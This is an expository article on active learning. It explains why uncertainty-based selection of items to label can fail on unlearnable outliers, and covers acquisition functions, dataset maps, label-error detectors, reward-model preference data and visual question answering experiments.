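# Unlearnable outliers in uncertainty-based selection of data to label

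## Choosing which items to label

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm selects the examples that people will label. It suits problems where unlabeled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive, such as medical scans that only a physician can classify. The simplest and most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which selects the items with the least certain predictions. The rationale is that if a model predicts an item's label with near certainty, and is usually right, paying someone to confirm the label wastes money that could be spent on labeling doubtful cases.

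Selecting the items a model is most uncertain about sometimes does no better than choosing at random. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. They proposed that some items stay uncertain because the model cannot learn them. For example, a model that cannot read lettering in a photograph will be uncertain about the question "What is the word on the wall?", so uncertainty-based selection picks it. Somebody then supplies the answer, but it doesn't help the model with the next question about a word on a wall. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, had already warned that an item can lie on a model's decision boundary and still be so unlike the rest of the data that labeling it improves the model little.

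### The labelling loop

Pool-based active learning, the most common version, starts with a large pool of unlabelled items. Lewis and Gale (1994) introduced the term "uncertainty sampling" in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They drew on existing texts because a text composed by an algorithm would probably mean nothing to the person labelling it. Later work broadly follows their procedure.

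1. People label a small number of items, the seed set, often a random draw.
2. The researchers train a model on the labelled items.
3. The model makes a prediction for every item in the pool, and an acquisition function turns each prediction into a score.
4. The highest-scoring items go to the labeller (the "oracle", in the literature's term) and then join the labelled set.
5. The researchers retrain the model on everything labelled so far and return to step 3, until the label budget runs out.

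In symbols, if $a(x, M)$ is the score that the acquisition function gives to item $x$ under the current model $M$, the next item to label is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \text{pool}} a(x, M).$$

The rules below differ only in what they use for $a$. Lewis and Gale argued against random sampling because it can miss rare categories. If one news story in a thousand belongs to a category and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no member of the category, and a classifier cannot learn a category from negative examples alone.

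Lewis and Gale thought it ideal to label one item per round. This is impractical with neural networks because a single extra item has no measurable effect on a large network and every round requires a full training run, as Sener and Savarese (2017) explain in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Researchers therefore label in batches, which may be a sizeable share of the pool (10 per cent for Karamcheti and colleagues).

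Researchers judge an acquisition function by plotting the model's accuracy against the number of labels and comparing the curve with that of a random baseline, which labels the same number of items drawn at random from the pool. A method's sample efficiency is the accuracy it reaches for a given number of labels. Settles considers one method superior to another if its curve lies above the other's for most or all of its length.

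These comparisons usually simulate the labeller. Researchers take a dataset that already has labels, hide most of them, and reveal a label when the acquisition function picks the item. Lewis and Gale did this with the categories of news stories. Karamcheti and colleagues did it with existing question-answering datasets, using a fixed percentage of each as the seed set and the rest as the pool. Simulation is cheaper than hiring labellers, because a fair comparison has to run every rule from the same starting point, on several models and with several repetitions. Each run selects different items, so a study with live labellers could end up paying to label most of the pool. Hidden labels also let researchers look back at what a rule picked and ask whether any model could have learnt it.

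The drawback of a simulated labeller is that it reproduces the dataset's errors. Lewis and Gale defined their categories by strings of letters in a keyword field, so a story about Julian Bond, the civil-rights leader, counted as a story about bonds. A human expert might have objected or skipped the story, but a simulated labeller only looks up the stored label, so it returns the wrong one every time.

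### Scores for uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose a classifier gives item $x$ a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for each possible label $c$. Least confidence scores the item by the probability that the top answer leaves over:

$$\mathrm{LC}(x) = 1 - \max_c \, p(c \mid x).$$

Settles interprets this as the model's own estimate of the chance that it will mislabel the item. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

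$$H[p(\cdot \mid x)] = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Entropy is zero when a single label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. With two labels, least confidence and entropy rank items identically, starting with the item whose probabilities are nearest to 0.5. With three or more, they can disagree. For example, least confidence ranks an item with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 above one with 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 (0.50 against 0.45), while entropy ranks the second item higher (1.44 bits against 1). The measures can differ in many ways in visual question answering, where one standard dataset has 3,130 possible answers.

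Both scores take a single network's probabilities at face value, and that is risky. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, point out that a network may assign a probability close to 1 to an input far from anything in its training data, without any justification for such certainty. Their remedy builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout the random switching continues at prediction time. One runs the same item through the network $T$ times, with different units off in each pass, and averages the results:

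$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(c \mid x).$$

Gal and Ghahramani showed that the procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps many plausible settings of a model's parameters and weights them by their probability given the data. Each pass can then be treated as one plausible version of the model. The entropy of the average prediction, $H[\bar p]$, is itself an acquisition function.

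The separate passes contain information that the average loses, and the disagreement score, BALD, makes use of it. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to find the item whose label would, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters. To compute this directly one would have to update the model for every item and every label it might turn out to have. But the quantity is equal to the mutual information between the unknown label and the parameters, and this can be rearranged into a difference between two entropies of predictions, which are cheap to compute. With Monte Carlo dropout, the form in which Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, brought it to neural networks, the estimate is

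$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) \approx H[\bar p(\cdot \mid x)] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t(\cdot \mid x)].$$

BALD stands for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. An item scores high only if the average prediction is uncertain while the individual passes are confident, which requires the passes to disagree. Consider two yes-or-no items. On the first, every pass gives 50 per cent to each answer. On the second, half the passes give 99 per cent to "yes" and half give 99 per cent to "no". The average prediction is 50–50 in both cases, so entropy scores both items at 1 bit. BALD scores the first at 0 and the second at about 0.92.

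Researchers commonly build a batch from the items with the highest individual BALD scores, as *BatchBALD* (2019) describes. This amounts to adding up the scores as though the items were unrelated. Near-copies of a high-scoring item also score high, so a batch can fill up with them.

Sener and Savarese's core-set selection method ignores the model's uncertainty. It picks the batch that minimizes the largest distance from any item to its nearest labelled item, so that no region of the data is far from a label.

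### What more data can and cannot remove

The two yes-or-no items above illustrate a distinction that *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) discusses at length. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the label itself. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and it should shrink as training data accumulate. New labels are worth collecting to reduce epistemic uncertainty. They don't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, just as more tosses of a fair coin don't make the next toss easier to predict.

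The BALD formula is also the usual way to quantify this distinction. Its first term measures total uncertainty, its second measures the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. If the measurement were exact, BALD would skip items whose labels are inherently random and select those whose uncertainty more data could resolve. But it is only an estimate, and according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), it can be very inaccurate when data are limited.

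Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the model one has in mind, and this difficulty matters more for items that a model cannot learn. Some of these items are aleatoric in the ordinary sense. "What is the person wearing?", another example from Karamcheti and colleagues, has several correct answers, and a dataset that records only one of them has in effect picked it at random. By contrast, anyone who can read knows the answer to the question about the word on the wall, so there is no chance in the label, but a model that cannot make out letters will stay uncertain however many such questions people answer for it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model may find structure in what another model has to treat as irreducible noise.

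Whether uncertainty can be reduced also depends on which data are collected. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) disputes Kendall and Gal's much-quoted definition of epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Young's counterexample has two kinds of input. All the training data are of the first kind, and their labels are fair coin-flips. Inputs of the second kind all share one label, fixed in advance by a single hidden coin-flip. A million more examples of the first kind would give no information about that label, whereas one labelled example of the second kind would reveal it. The uncertainty about the second kind is therefore epistemic by the standard measure, but more data of the first kind will never reduce it. Young concludes that reducibility is a property of the uncertainty together with a way of collecting data,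 not of the uncertainty alone.

"Unlearnable" is also a relative term. An item is unlearnable if a given model, with the data available, does not learn to predict its label and learns nothing from it that generalizes. The item may become ordinary with a better model or a different source of data.

### Reward models and preference pairs

Labels are also scarce in the training of AI assistants, where people usually label comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reviews a method in which people look at two pieces of behaviour and say which they prefer, rather than writing a formula for good behaviour. For a language model, each item is a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a label marking the better one. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any response a numerical score, and developers then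 train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$ summed over the pairs. A pair adds about 0.05 to this sum if the model ranks it correctly by three points, and about 3.05 if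 the model ranks it wrongly by the same margin.

These methods also apply to the labelling loop, where the pool consists of pairs that nobody has compared yet and each pair has two possible labels. In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues extended BALD to preferences by treating each pair as one input to a yes-or-no classifier. Their formula for the probability differs from Bradley-Terry only in the shape of its curve. Least confidence and entropy both select the pairs whose two scores are closest together. Some of these pairs are near-ties, where the responses are almost equally good and the label is close to a coin flip. In others, one response is plainly better but the reward model gives both similar scores. A single reward model's scores do not separate the two cases, but disagreement among several reward models might. Kaufmann and colleagues list such ensembles, along with Bayesian methods, as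 the main ways of representing epistemic uncertainty in this setting.

Some labelling schemes let people mark a pair that is hard to judge as "equally good", which training commonly treats as a 50% chance of preferring each item. Others also offer "incomparable", and pairs marked this way are dropped from the data even though the labeller has already spent time on them.

The labeller's time is the real constraint. Even before language models, good labels could be very slow to produce. Settles cites an estimate that trained linguists take 400 times as long as a recording lasts to mark up its individual speech sounds, and he notes that labelling genes and diseases in biomedical text usually takes biologists with doctorates. Judging a model's outputs can be just as demanding. The labeller has to read the prompt and both responses, and if these are proofs, programs or medical advice, has to be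 competent to check them. The result is one choice between two options, which provides at most one bit of information. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that people find comparisons easier to give than ratings, but that each comparison conveys relatively little information.

People must keep labelling after the reward model is first trained. In the general algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, training the reward model alternates with training the system that learns from it. That system produces new behaviour, and people compare samples of it in the next round. The paper calls it crucial to keep the number of questions to humans low, and recommends active learning to do so. At half an hour a pair, an expert can label two hundred selected pairs in a hundred hours. If the reward model cannot learn a quarter of those pairs, fifty labels are wasted.

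## Dataset maps: spotting hard items from a model's training record

We can tell whether a model can learn an item only after the item has a label and the model has trained on it. A neural network usually goes through its training data several times, in passes called epochs. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability that a network gave to each item's correct label at the end of every epoch. They plotted each item by the average of these probabilities and by how much the probabilities varied between epochs. This dataset map shows which items the network learned right away, which ones its predictions kept changing on, and which it never got right. Karamcheti and colleagues later used such maps to investigate why active learning failed in visual question answering.

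### Three numbers for each item

Suppose training lasts $E$ epochs, and after epoch $e$ the model gives the correct label $y^*$ of item $x$ the probability $p_e(y^* \mid x)$. Map confidence is the mean of these probabilities:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y^* \mid x).$$

Variability is their standard deviation:

$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y^* \mid x) - \hat\mu\bigr)^2}.$$

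Correctness is the fraction of epochs in which the correct label is also the model's top answer:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\arg\max_y \, p_e(y \mid x) = y^*\bigr].$$

Here are three invented items from a task with two possible labels, over six epochs.

| Item | Probability of the correct label, epochs 1 to 6 | Map confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
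| Easy | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 6/6 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30, 0.75, 0.20, 0.85, 0.35, 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 3/6 |
| Hard to learn | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0/6 |

The ambiguous item's probabilities add up to 3.30, which gives a mean of 0.55. The squared distances from that mean add up to 0.445, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.445/6, or 0.27.

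Map confidence differs from the model's confidence in its own top answer, so a low position on the map does not by itself show that an uncertainty score would have picked the item. After the sixth epoch, the model gives the hard item's correct label a probability of 0.10 and the wrong label 0.90. Uncertainty sampling would pass over this item because the model is sure of its wrong answer. In a task with thousands of possible answers, the correct one can have a probability near zero because the model has spread its probability thinly over all of them. The item is then both low on the map and highly uncertain.

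### The regions of the map

The map puts variability on the horizontal axis and map confidence on the vertical. Easy-to-learn items sit at the top left, hard-to-learn items at the bottom left, and ambiguous items on the right. Swayamdipta and colleagues drew maps of four English datasets with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and all four had this layout. The shape is partly due to arithmetic, because probabilities with mean $\hat\mu$ cannot have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}$. An item near the top or bottom of the map therefore has to lie towards the left, and only items with middling confidence can reach the far right.

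The regions have no natural borders, so to study one, the researchers ranked the items by the relevant measure and took the top third. The discussion of when hard items help covers what happens to a model trained on one region alone.

SNLI has about 550,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. WinoGrande has about 40,000 sentences with a blank and two candidate words to fill it, and choosing between them takes common sense. Most items in both datasets are easy. In one easy SNLI pair, the first sentence describes four musicians playing in the street and the second describes a child in a car at a drive-through, which is a contradiction. In one hard-to-learn pair, the first sentence describes a group of men driving a blue car and the second says one woman is driving it. The dataset wrongly labels this pair as an entailment.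 WinoGrande has far fewer hard-to-learn items, perhaps because its makers checked the labels rigorously after collecting them.

### A test with planted errors

Examples like the blue car suggested that hard-to-learn items are often labelling mistakes. To test this, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1 per cent of WinoGrande's training items and retrained the model. They chose items from the easy-to-learn region to avoid flipping labels that were already wrong. The flipped items fell in confidence, and some also became more variable.

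The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell flipped items from clean ones using only map confidence. It made no mistakes on a test set with equal numbers of both. A classifier that used variability instead reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of only 70 per cent. On the original, unflipped data, the confidence classifier flagged 31 of WinoGrande's roughly 40,000 items and about 15,000 of SNLI's.

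Two of the researchers relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged items by hand, without seeing the original labels or knowing which items the classifier had flagged. On WinoGrande they judged 67 per cent of the flagged items to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13 per cent of the unflagged ones. On SNLI the figures were 76 and 4 per cent. The paper describes a sample of 50 items from each group, but this cannot be right for WinoGrande if the classifier flagged only 31 items. In that case, the 67 per cent is based on at most 31 items.

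A flag is therefore a good reason to recheck an item, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the label is right. If 13 per cent of WinoGrande's unflagged items really have a wrong or debatable label, the classifier missed about 5,000 such items and caught about 20. This is probably because it was trained on planted errors that were unusually easy to detect, since each contradicted a label the model had predicted with high confidence. Such a classifier will tend to miss errors on items where the model's confidence was never high.

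Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) ran a small replication in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*. They trained a lighter model on SNLI for six epochs and also found wrong labels when they browsed the hard-to-learn items. One item was labeled a contradiction even though its premise describes two dogs playing in the snow and its hypothesis says two dogs are outside. They did not count how common such errors were.

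### What moves an item on the map

A map is of little use if it changes with every training run. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on WinoGrande with five random seeds, which change the model's starting point, and found an average correlation across runs of 0.75 or higher for both confidence and variability.

They also compared the map with Monte Carlo dropout, which is used to compute the usual disagreement scores. For each item, they took the mean and standard deviation of the correct label's probability over many dropout passes instead of over epochs. The two means correlated at about 0.45 and the two standard deviations at about 0.39. Squaring these correlations gives shared variance of about 20 and 15 per cent, so neither method can replace the other. Some of the difference may arise because the model behind the map had trained on these items and the dropout model had not.

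The map also depends on the model used to draw it. RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT produce maps of WinoGrande with similar outlines, but the same item can fall in different regions. Simpler networks produce maps with blurrier regions. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, repeated the comparison on a set of film-review sentences with four models, one of them built on the newer and much larger Llama-3.1-8B. Most items moved only slightly between models. Sentences written by a language model were less consistent than those written by people, with some easier for one architecture and harder for another. *FTFT*, a 2023 paper on fine-tuning, also reports earlier work in which a map drawn with one language model, ELECTRA, helped train a different one, DeBERTaV3.

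The fine-tuning method can also change where items fall on the map. Developers often adapt large models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, used about 1,500 SNLI items, each labeled by 100 people. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's error on items people disagreed about fell during training, but with LoRA it rose in all six models Steele tried, including two language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The rise was about the same when the model trained on the full spread of the 100 answers rather than on the majority answer, so noisy labels were not the cause. An item may therefore look unlearnable under LoRA but learnable when all the parameters are trained.

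### Why is an item hard?

Low map confidence has at least four possible causes. If the label is wrong, one would correct it. If the item has several defensible labels, one would collect several opinions. If it is a rare case with few others like it in the data, one would look for more examples. If the label is right and the item is ordinary but beyond the model's ability, like a question about lettering for a model that cannot read, one would perhaps stop buying labels for such items.

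Much of what is hard for a model is not hard for people, so human disagreement is of limited use for picking out the ambiguous items. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that low map confidence often went with disagreement in SNLI's development set, where five people had labelled each item. But with 100 labels per item, Steele found that only 33 per cent of the most contested items fell in the hard-to-learn region, and only 24 per cent of the items with strong consensus fell in the easy-to-learn one. Disagreement accounted for at most about 18 per cent of the variation in how fast the model learned an item.

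Several other tools work from the same kind of evidence and try to say more about the cause.

**Usable information.** *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) starts with the example of encrypted text. An encrypted film review still contains information about whether the reviewer liked the film, since anyone with the key can recover it, but a language model can no longer use that information to predict the verdict. V-usable information is the amount of information that a given family of models, V, can extract.

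To measure it for a single item, one fine-tunes the model twice: once normally, giving $g'$, and once with every input replaced by an empty string, giving $g$, which can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise V-usable information (PVI) of an item $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y).$$

Suppose two labels are equally common, so $g$ gives each a probability of 0.5. If $g'$ gives the correct label 0.9, the PVI is 0.85 bits. If $g'$ gives it 0.5, the input contributed nothing and the PVI is zero. If $g'$ gives it 0.05, the PVI is −3.3 bits, and the model would have done better by ignoring the input. PVI is calculated on items that $g'$ has not trained on, which is an advantage over a dataset map, where a large network may memorise a wrong label in the later epochs and so raise the item's confidence on the map.

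PVI comes close to defining an unlearnable item, such as the photograph of the wall, which contains the answer but not in a form that the model can use. However, a low PVI does not identify the cause. Among the ten SNLI test items with the lowest PVI for BERT, one is a labelling error, in which the dataset says that a description of a woman laughing entails that she is not laughing. Another pairs women enjoying table tennis with women playing ping pong, which is correctly labelled as entailment but which BERT gets wrong. Different models agreed well on PVI for SNLI, with correlations above 0.80, but the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from which the models could extract less information. PVI is thus noisier on data that is hard for models to use, where finding unlearnable items matters most.

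**Area under the margin.** Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, set out to separate mislabelled items from items that are merely difficult. They use logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. If $z_y^{(t)}(x)$ is the logit of the label in the dataset after epoch $t$, the margin is its lead over the highest other logit, and the area under the margin (AUM) is the average lead over $T$ epochs:

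$$\mathrm{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Bigr).$$

If a picture of a bird is mislabelled "dog", training on it pushes the network towards "dog", while training on the correctly labelled birds pushes it towards "bird". The "bird" logit is well ahead for most of training, so the picture's AUM is strongly negative. For a correctly labelled dog of an unusual breed, no large group of similar pictures with another label pushes the network away from "dog", so the "dog" logit eventually takes the lead and the AUM ends up positive.

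The AUM low enough to suggest a wrong label varies between datasets, so the researchers set the cut-off by planting mislabelled items. In a dataset with $c$ classes and $N$ items, they move $N/(c+1)$ random items to an extra class, which would be about 450 of 45,000 pictures with 100 classes. The network can learn these labels only by memorising the individual pictures. The researchers count any other item as mislabelled if its AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile for the planted items. They stop training about halfway, before the network has memorised much, and do a second run with different planted items to check the ones planted in the first.

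On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, this procedure removed 13 per cent of the training data and lowered the test error from 33.0 to 31.8 per cent. On photographs collected automatically from web searches, it removed 17.8 per cent and lowered the error from 21.4 to 19.8 per cent. The procedure works poorly when labelling mistakes are frequent and systematic. If 40 per cent of all birds are labelled "dog", training on the other birds no longer consistently moves the model towards predicting "bird". On the ten-class CIFAR-10 with errors of this type, training on the cleaned data gave a test error of 41.3 per cent, hardly better than 43.7 per cent without cleaning.

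Unlearnable items break Pleiss and colleagues' assumption that every correctly labelled item, easy or hard, helps a model to generalise. If a network can fit a correct label only by memorising it, the item should behave in training much like the planted items, and AUM may flag it as mislabelled. That would be useful to someone who wants to discard useless items, but a false alarm for someone looking for labels to correct.

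**Second-split forgetting.** Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, add a second stage of training. They divide the data into two random halves, A and B, train a network on A until it gets every item right, and then continue training on B alone. For each item in A they note two times, with $\hat y^{\,t}$ standing for the network's prediction after epoch $t$ of the stage in question:

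$$\text{learning time} = \min\{t^* : \hat y^{\,t} = y \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\} \quad \text{(training on A)},$$

$$\text{forgetting time} = \min\{t^* : \hat y^{\,t} \ne y \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\} \quad \text{(training on B)}.$$

Mislabelled and rare items both take a long time to learn, but the network forgets mislabelled ones faster. If a bird is mislabelled as a dog, half B still contains plenty of correctly labelled birds, and training on these soon makes the network forget the wrong label. Half B contains few or no items similar to a rare one, so nothing there contradicts what the network has memorised, and it forgets the rare item slowly. Complex items belong to a group that takes longer to learn but is well represented in both halves, so training on B reinforces them and the network doesn't forget them. Maini and colleagues proved versions of these three results for a simplified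 linear model, and found the same pattern in image classifiers. To test complex items, for instance, they mixed photographs into a dataset of handwritten digits. The photographs took about as long to learn as mislabelled items, but the network soon forgot only the mislabelled ones.

They tested how well each measure detects label errors by corrupting 10 per cent of the labels and checking how it ranked the corrupted items. The score below is the probability that a measure ranks a random corrupted item as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. One of the rival measures, the probability of the given label accumulated over training, is effectively the same as map confidence.

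| Measure | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Map confidence | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Forgetting time clearly beats map confidence on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes, but not on the other two datasets. Its main advantage is that its mistakes do less harm to accuracy. Removing the items that took longest to learn hurt accuracy more than removing items at random, because many of them were rare and useful. Removing the items forgotten first improved accuracy when the data contained label errors, and did less harm than random removal when it contained none. The method needs a suitable learning rate in the second stage, because the network forgets nothing if the rate is too low and everything if it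 is too high.

None of these image experiments covers the fourth cause, because the network could learn all the complex items properly. If a model can answer a common type of question only by memorising each instance, the second half of the data would not help it retain those answers, and whether it would forget them quickly or slowly remains untested.

### Comparisons since 2025

The more recent comparisons also focus on wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compares AUM, average training error, map confidence, variability and several other measures on simple neural networks with corrupted labels. EL2N did best, scoring between 0.977 and 0.999 on the scale used in the table above. It measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the given label, here averaged over the first ten epochs. This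 result is limited evidence against dataset maps, because with two labels EL2N equals $\sqrt{2}$ times one minus the probability of the given label, so over the same epochs it ranks items exactly as map confidence does.

All these measures use the label. The same paper also tested scores based on predictions alone, such as the gap between the two most probable answers, but this gap scored only between about 0.59 and 0.91, depending on the setting. Before an item is labelled, active learning can use only scores of this kind. A map of the whole pool is therefore possible only in a simulation, where every label is known. In practice, a map of the labelled items can show how the labelling budget was spent, but using it to choose further items requires a way to deal with the missing labels, which the later discussion of selection rules covers.

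*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) includes image datasets with real human labelling errors, such as a version of CIFAR-10 in which 9 or 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, depending on how the annotators' answers are combined. The paper assumes that every mislabelled item a method detects is then labelled correctly, though it acknowledges that relabelling often goes wrong in practice. This is a reasonable way to compare error detectors, but it leaves out items that the model cannot learn, where relabelling means paying a second fee for the same answer.

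### Maps for language-model data

The original maps covered tasks with one label per item. Lago and colleagues extended them to tasks with many labels, such as marking all the emotions in a message or the part of speech of every word in a sentence. For the emotions, they average the probabilities of all the correct labels after each epoch, then compute confidence and variability from the averages. Averaging partly cancels out fluctuations in the separate labels, so variability shrinks and the familiar curve of the map disappears. Variability is therefore not comparable between tasks of different types.

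They also mapped training data written by language models. On the emotion task, Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, produced hardly any hard-to-learn examples, although the human-written data had some. On grammatical parsing it produced no easy-to-learn examples, probably because its parses were often faulty. Generated data with few hard items may therefore be missing the difficult cases, and generated data with many may have bad labels.

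In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) adapted the dataset map to preference data. They score every response to a prompt with an existing reward model, with a language model acting as judge, or by similarity to a reference answer. They then plot each prompt with the average of its scores on the vertical axis and their variance on the horizontal axis. This requires no training record or human preference labels, so one can draw the map before paying for any labels. Scoring against a reference answer cost about half a cent per item, compared with an estimated 67 cents for a human preference label.

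High variance on this map means nearly the opposite of high variability on the original one. It marks prompts where one response is much better than another and the comparison is easy, while near-ties have low variance. The map cannot show whether a reward model would learn to predict the label, because it contains no record of a model being trained to do so. Lee and colleagues separately compare the human preference labels with the automatic scores and treat poor agreement as a sign of possible labelling errors. This check depends on the scorer's accuracy, so if the scorer cannot tell a sound proof from a flawed one, a careful expert's label will look like an error.

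## Visual question answering: active selection against random choice

In an early test on visual question answering, active learning needed fewer labels than random choice to reach the same accuracy. Lin and Parikh, in *Active Learning for Visual Question Answering* (2017), trained a model on 50,000 labelled questions, then let an acquisition function choose 2,000 more at a time until the model had 150,000. They used two versions of a dataset of questions about photographs. The second version pairs each question with two similar photographs that have different answers, so a model has to use the picture to do well. On the first version, the model needed 88,000 labels to reach 51 per cent accuracy with random choice and 64,000 with active selection, which is 27.3 per cent fewer. On the second, the reduction was 19.0 per cent.

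Lin and Parikh compared entropy, BALD and a rule of their own, which picks the questions whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about a given set of test questions. They thought that if the pool contained questions the model was very unsure about but lacked the capacity to learn, entropy would pick them and BALD would skip them. But 83 per cent of the questions that entropy and BALD picked were the same, so BALD cannot have skipped many of entropy's choices. Each rule shared about 27 per cent of its picks with random choice, which is roughly the overlap expected by chance when every run takes 100,000 questions from a pool of under 400,000.

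When Lin and Parikh started with seed sets of 20,000 questions or fewer, however, active selection did not beat random choice until the model had 30,000 to 50,000 labels. Entropy and BALD also did poorly when they tested the model only on yes-or-no questions, because both methods tended to pick harder, open-ended questions that had little to do with the test.

### Five models and four datasets

Karamcheti and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2021, with five models. Two are logistic regressions, one representing a picture as a grid of regions and the other as the objects detected in it. The third, LSTM-CNN, combines a recurrent network for the question with a convolutional network for the picture. The fourth, BUTD (Bottom-Up Top-Down Attention), learns which of the detected objects to attend to, and won a 2017 competition in visual question answering. The fifth, LXMERT, is a 2019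 transformer pretrained on pictures and text together. The public version of LXMERT had already been trained on questions from the test datasets, so the researchers obtained a copy from its makers that had not.

| Dataset | Questions available | Pool size used | Possible answers | Batch (10% of the pool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Sports | 5,411 | 5,000 | 20 | 500 |
| VQA-Food | 4,082 | 4,000 | 20 | 400 |
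| VQA-2 | 411,272 | 400,000 | 3,130 | 40,000 |
| GQA | 943,000 | 900,000 | 1,842 | 90,000 |

VQA-2 is the second of Lin and Parikh's datasets, without the questions whose answers appear fewer than nine times. GQA consists of computer-generated questions that test reasoning in several steps, such as what is inside the bottle that the glasses are to the right of. The researchers made VQA-Sports and VQA-Food by keeping only the VQA-2 questions whose answer is one of 20 common sports or foods. Active learning had mostly succeeded on tasks with few possible answers, such as recognising handwritten digits, so they wanted to know whether the thousands of answers in VQA-2 caused any failure.

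Karamcheti and colleagues count eight active learning methods, but the list of options in their published code shows that one is the random baseline. The other seven are least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over ten dropout passes, BALD, and three versions of core-set selection that measure the distance between items by picture, by question or by both. Exact core-set selection on VQA-2 would have taken up to nine days per run, so the researchers used a faster approximation there. They also left core-set selection out for LXMERT, so the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against the uncertainty scores.

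The researchers designed the experiments to address three familiar reasons active learning can fail. A seed set may be too small for the model's uncertainty to be meaningful, so they tried seed sets of 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent of each dataset. A batch may fill up with near-copies, which core-set selection avoids. A network's probabilities may poorly reflect its real uncertainty, so they included the dropout methods.

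### Almost no gain over random choice

None of the seven rules reliably beat random choice. On VQA-Sports, with a seed set of 500 questions, they all did as well as random choice for BUTD and worse for LXMERT. On VQA-2, with a seed set of 40,000, they did about as well as random choice, and on GQA they did as well or slightly worse.

The one exception was least confidence with the LSTM-CNN model, which needed slightly fewer labels than random choice on VQA-Sports and also did better on VQA-Food. The researchers discount this result because LSTM-CNN had the highest training variance of all their models. They may be right, but Lin and Parikh obtained their savings with a model of the same type, so the exception may not be just noise. However, Karamcheti and colleagues found no such saving with LSTM-CNN on the full VQA-2 dataset.

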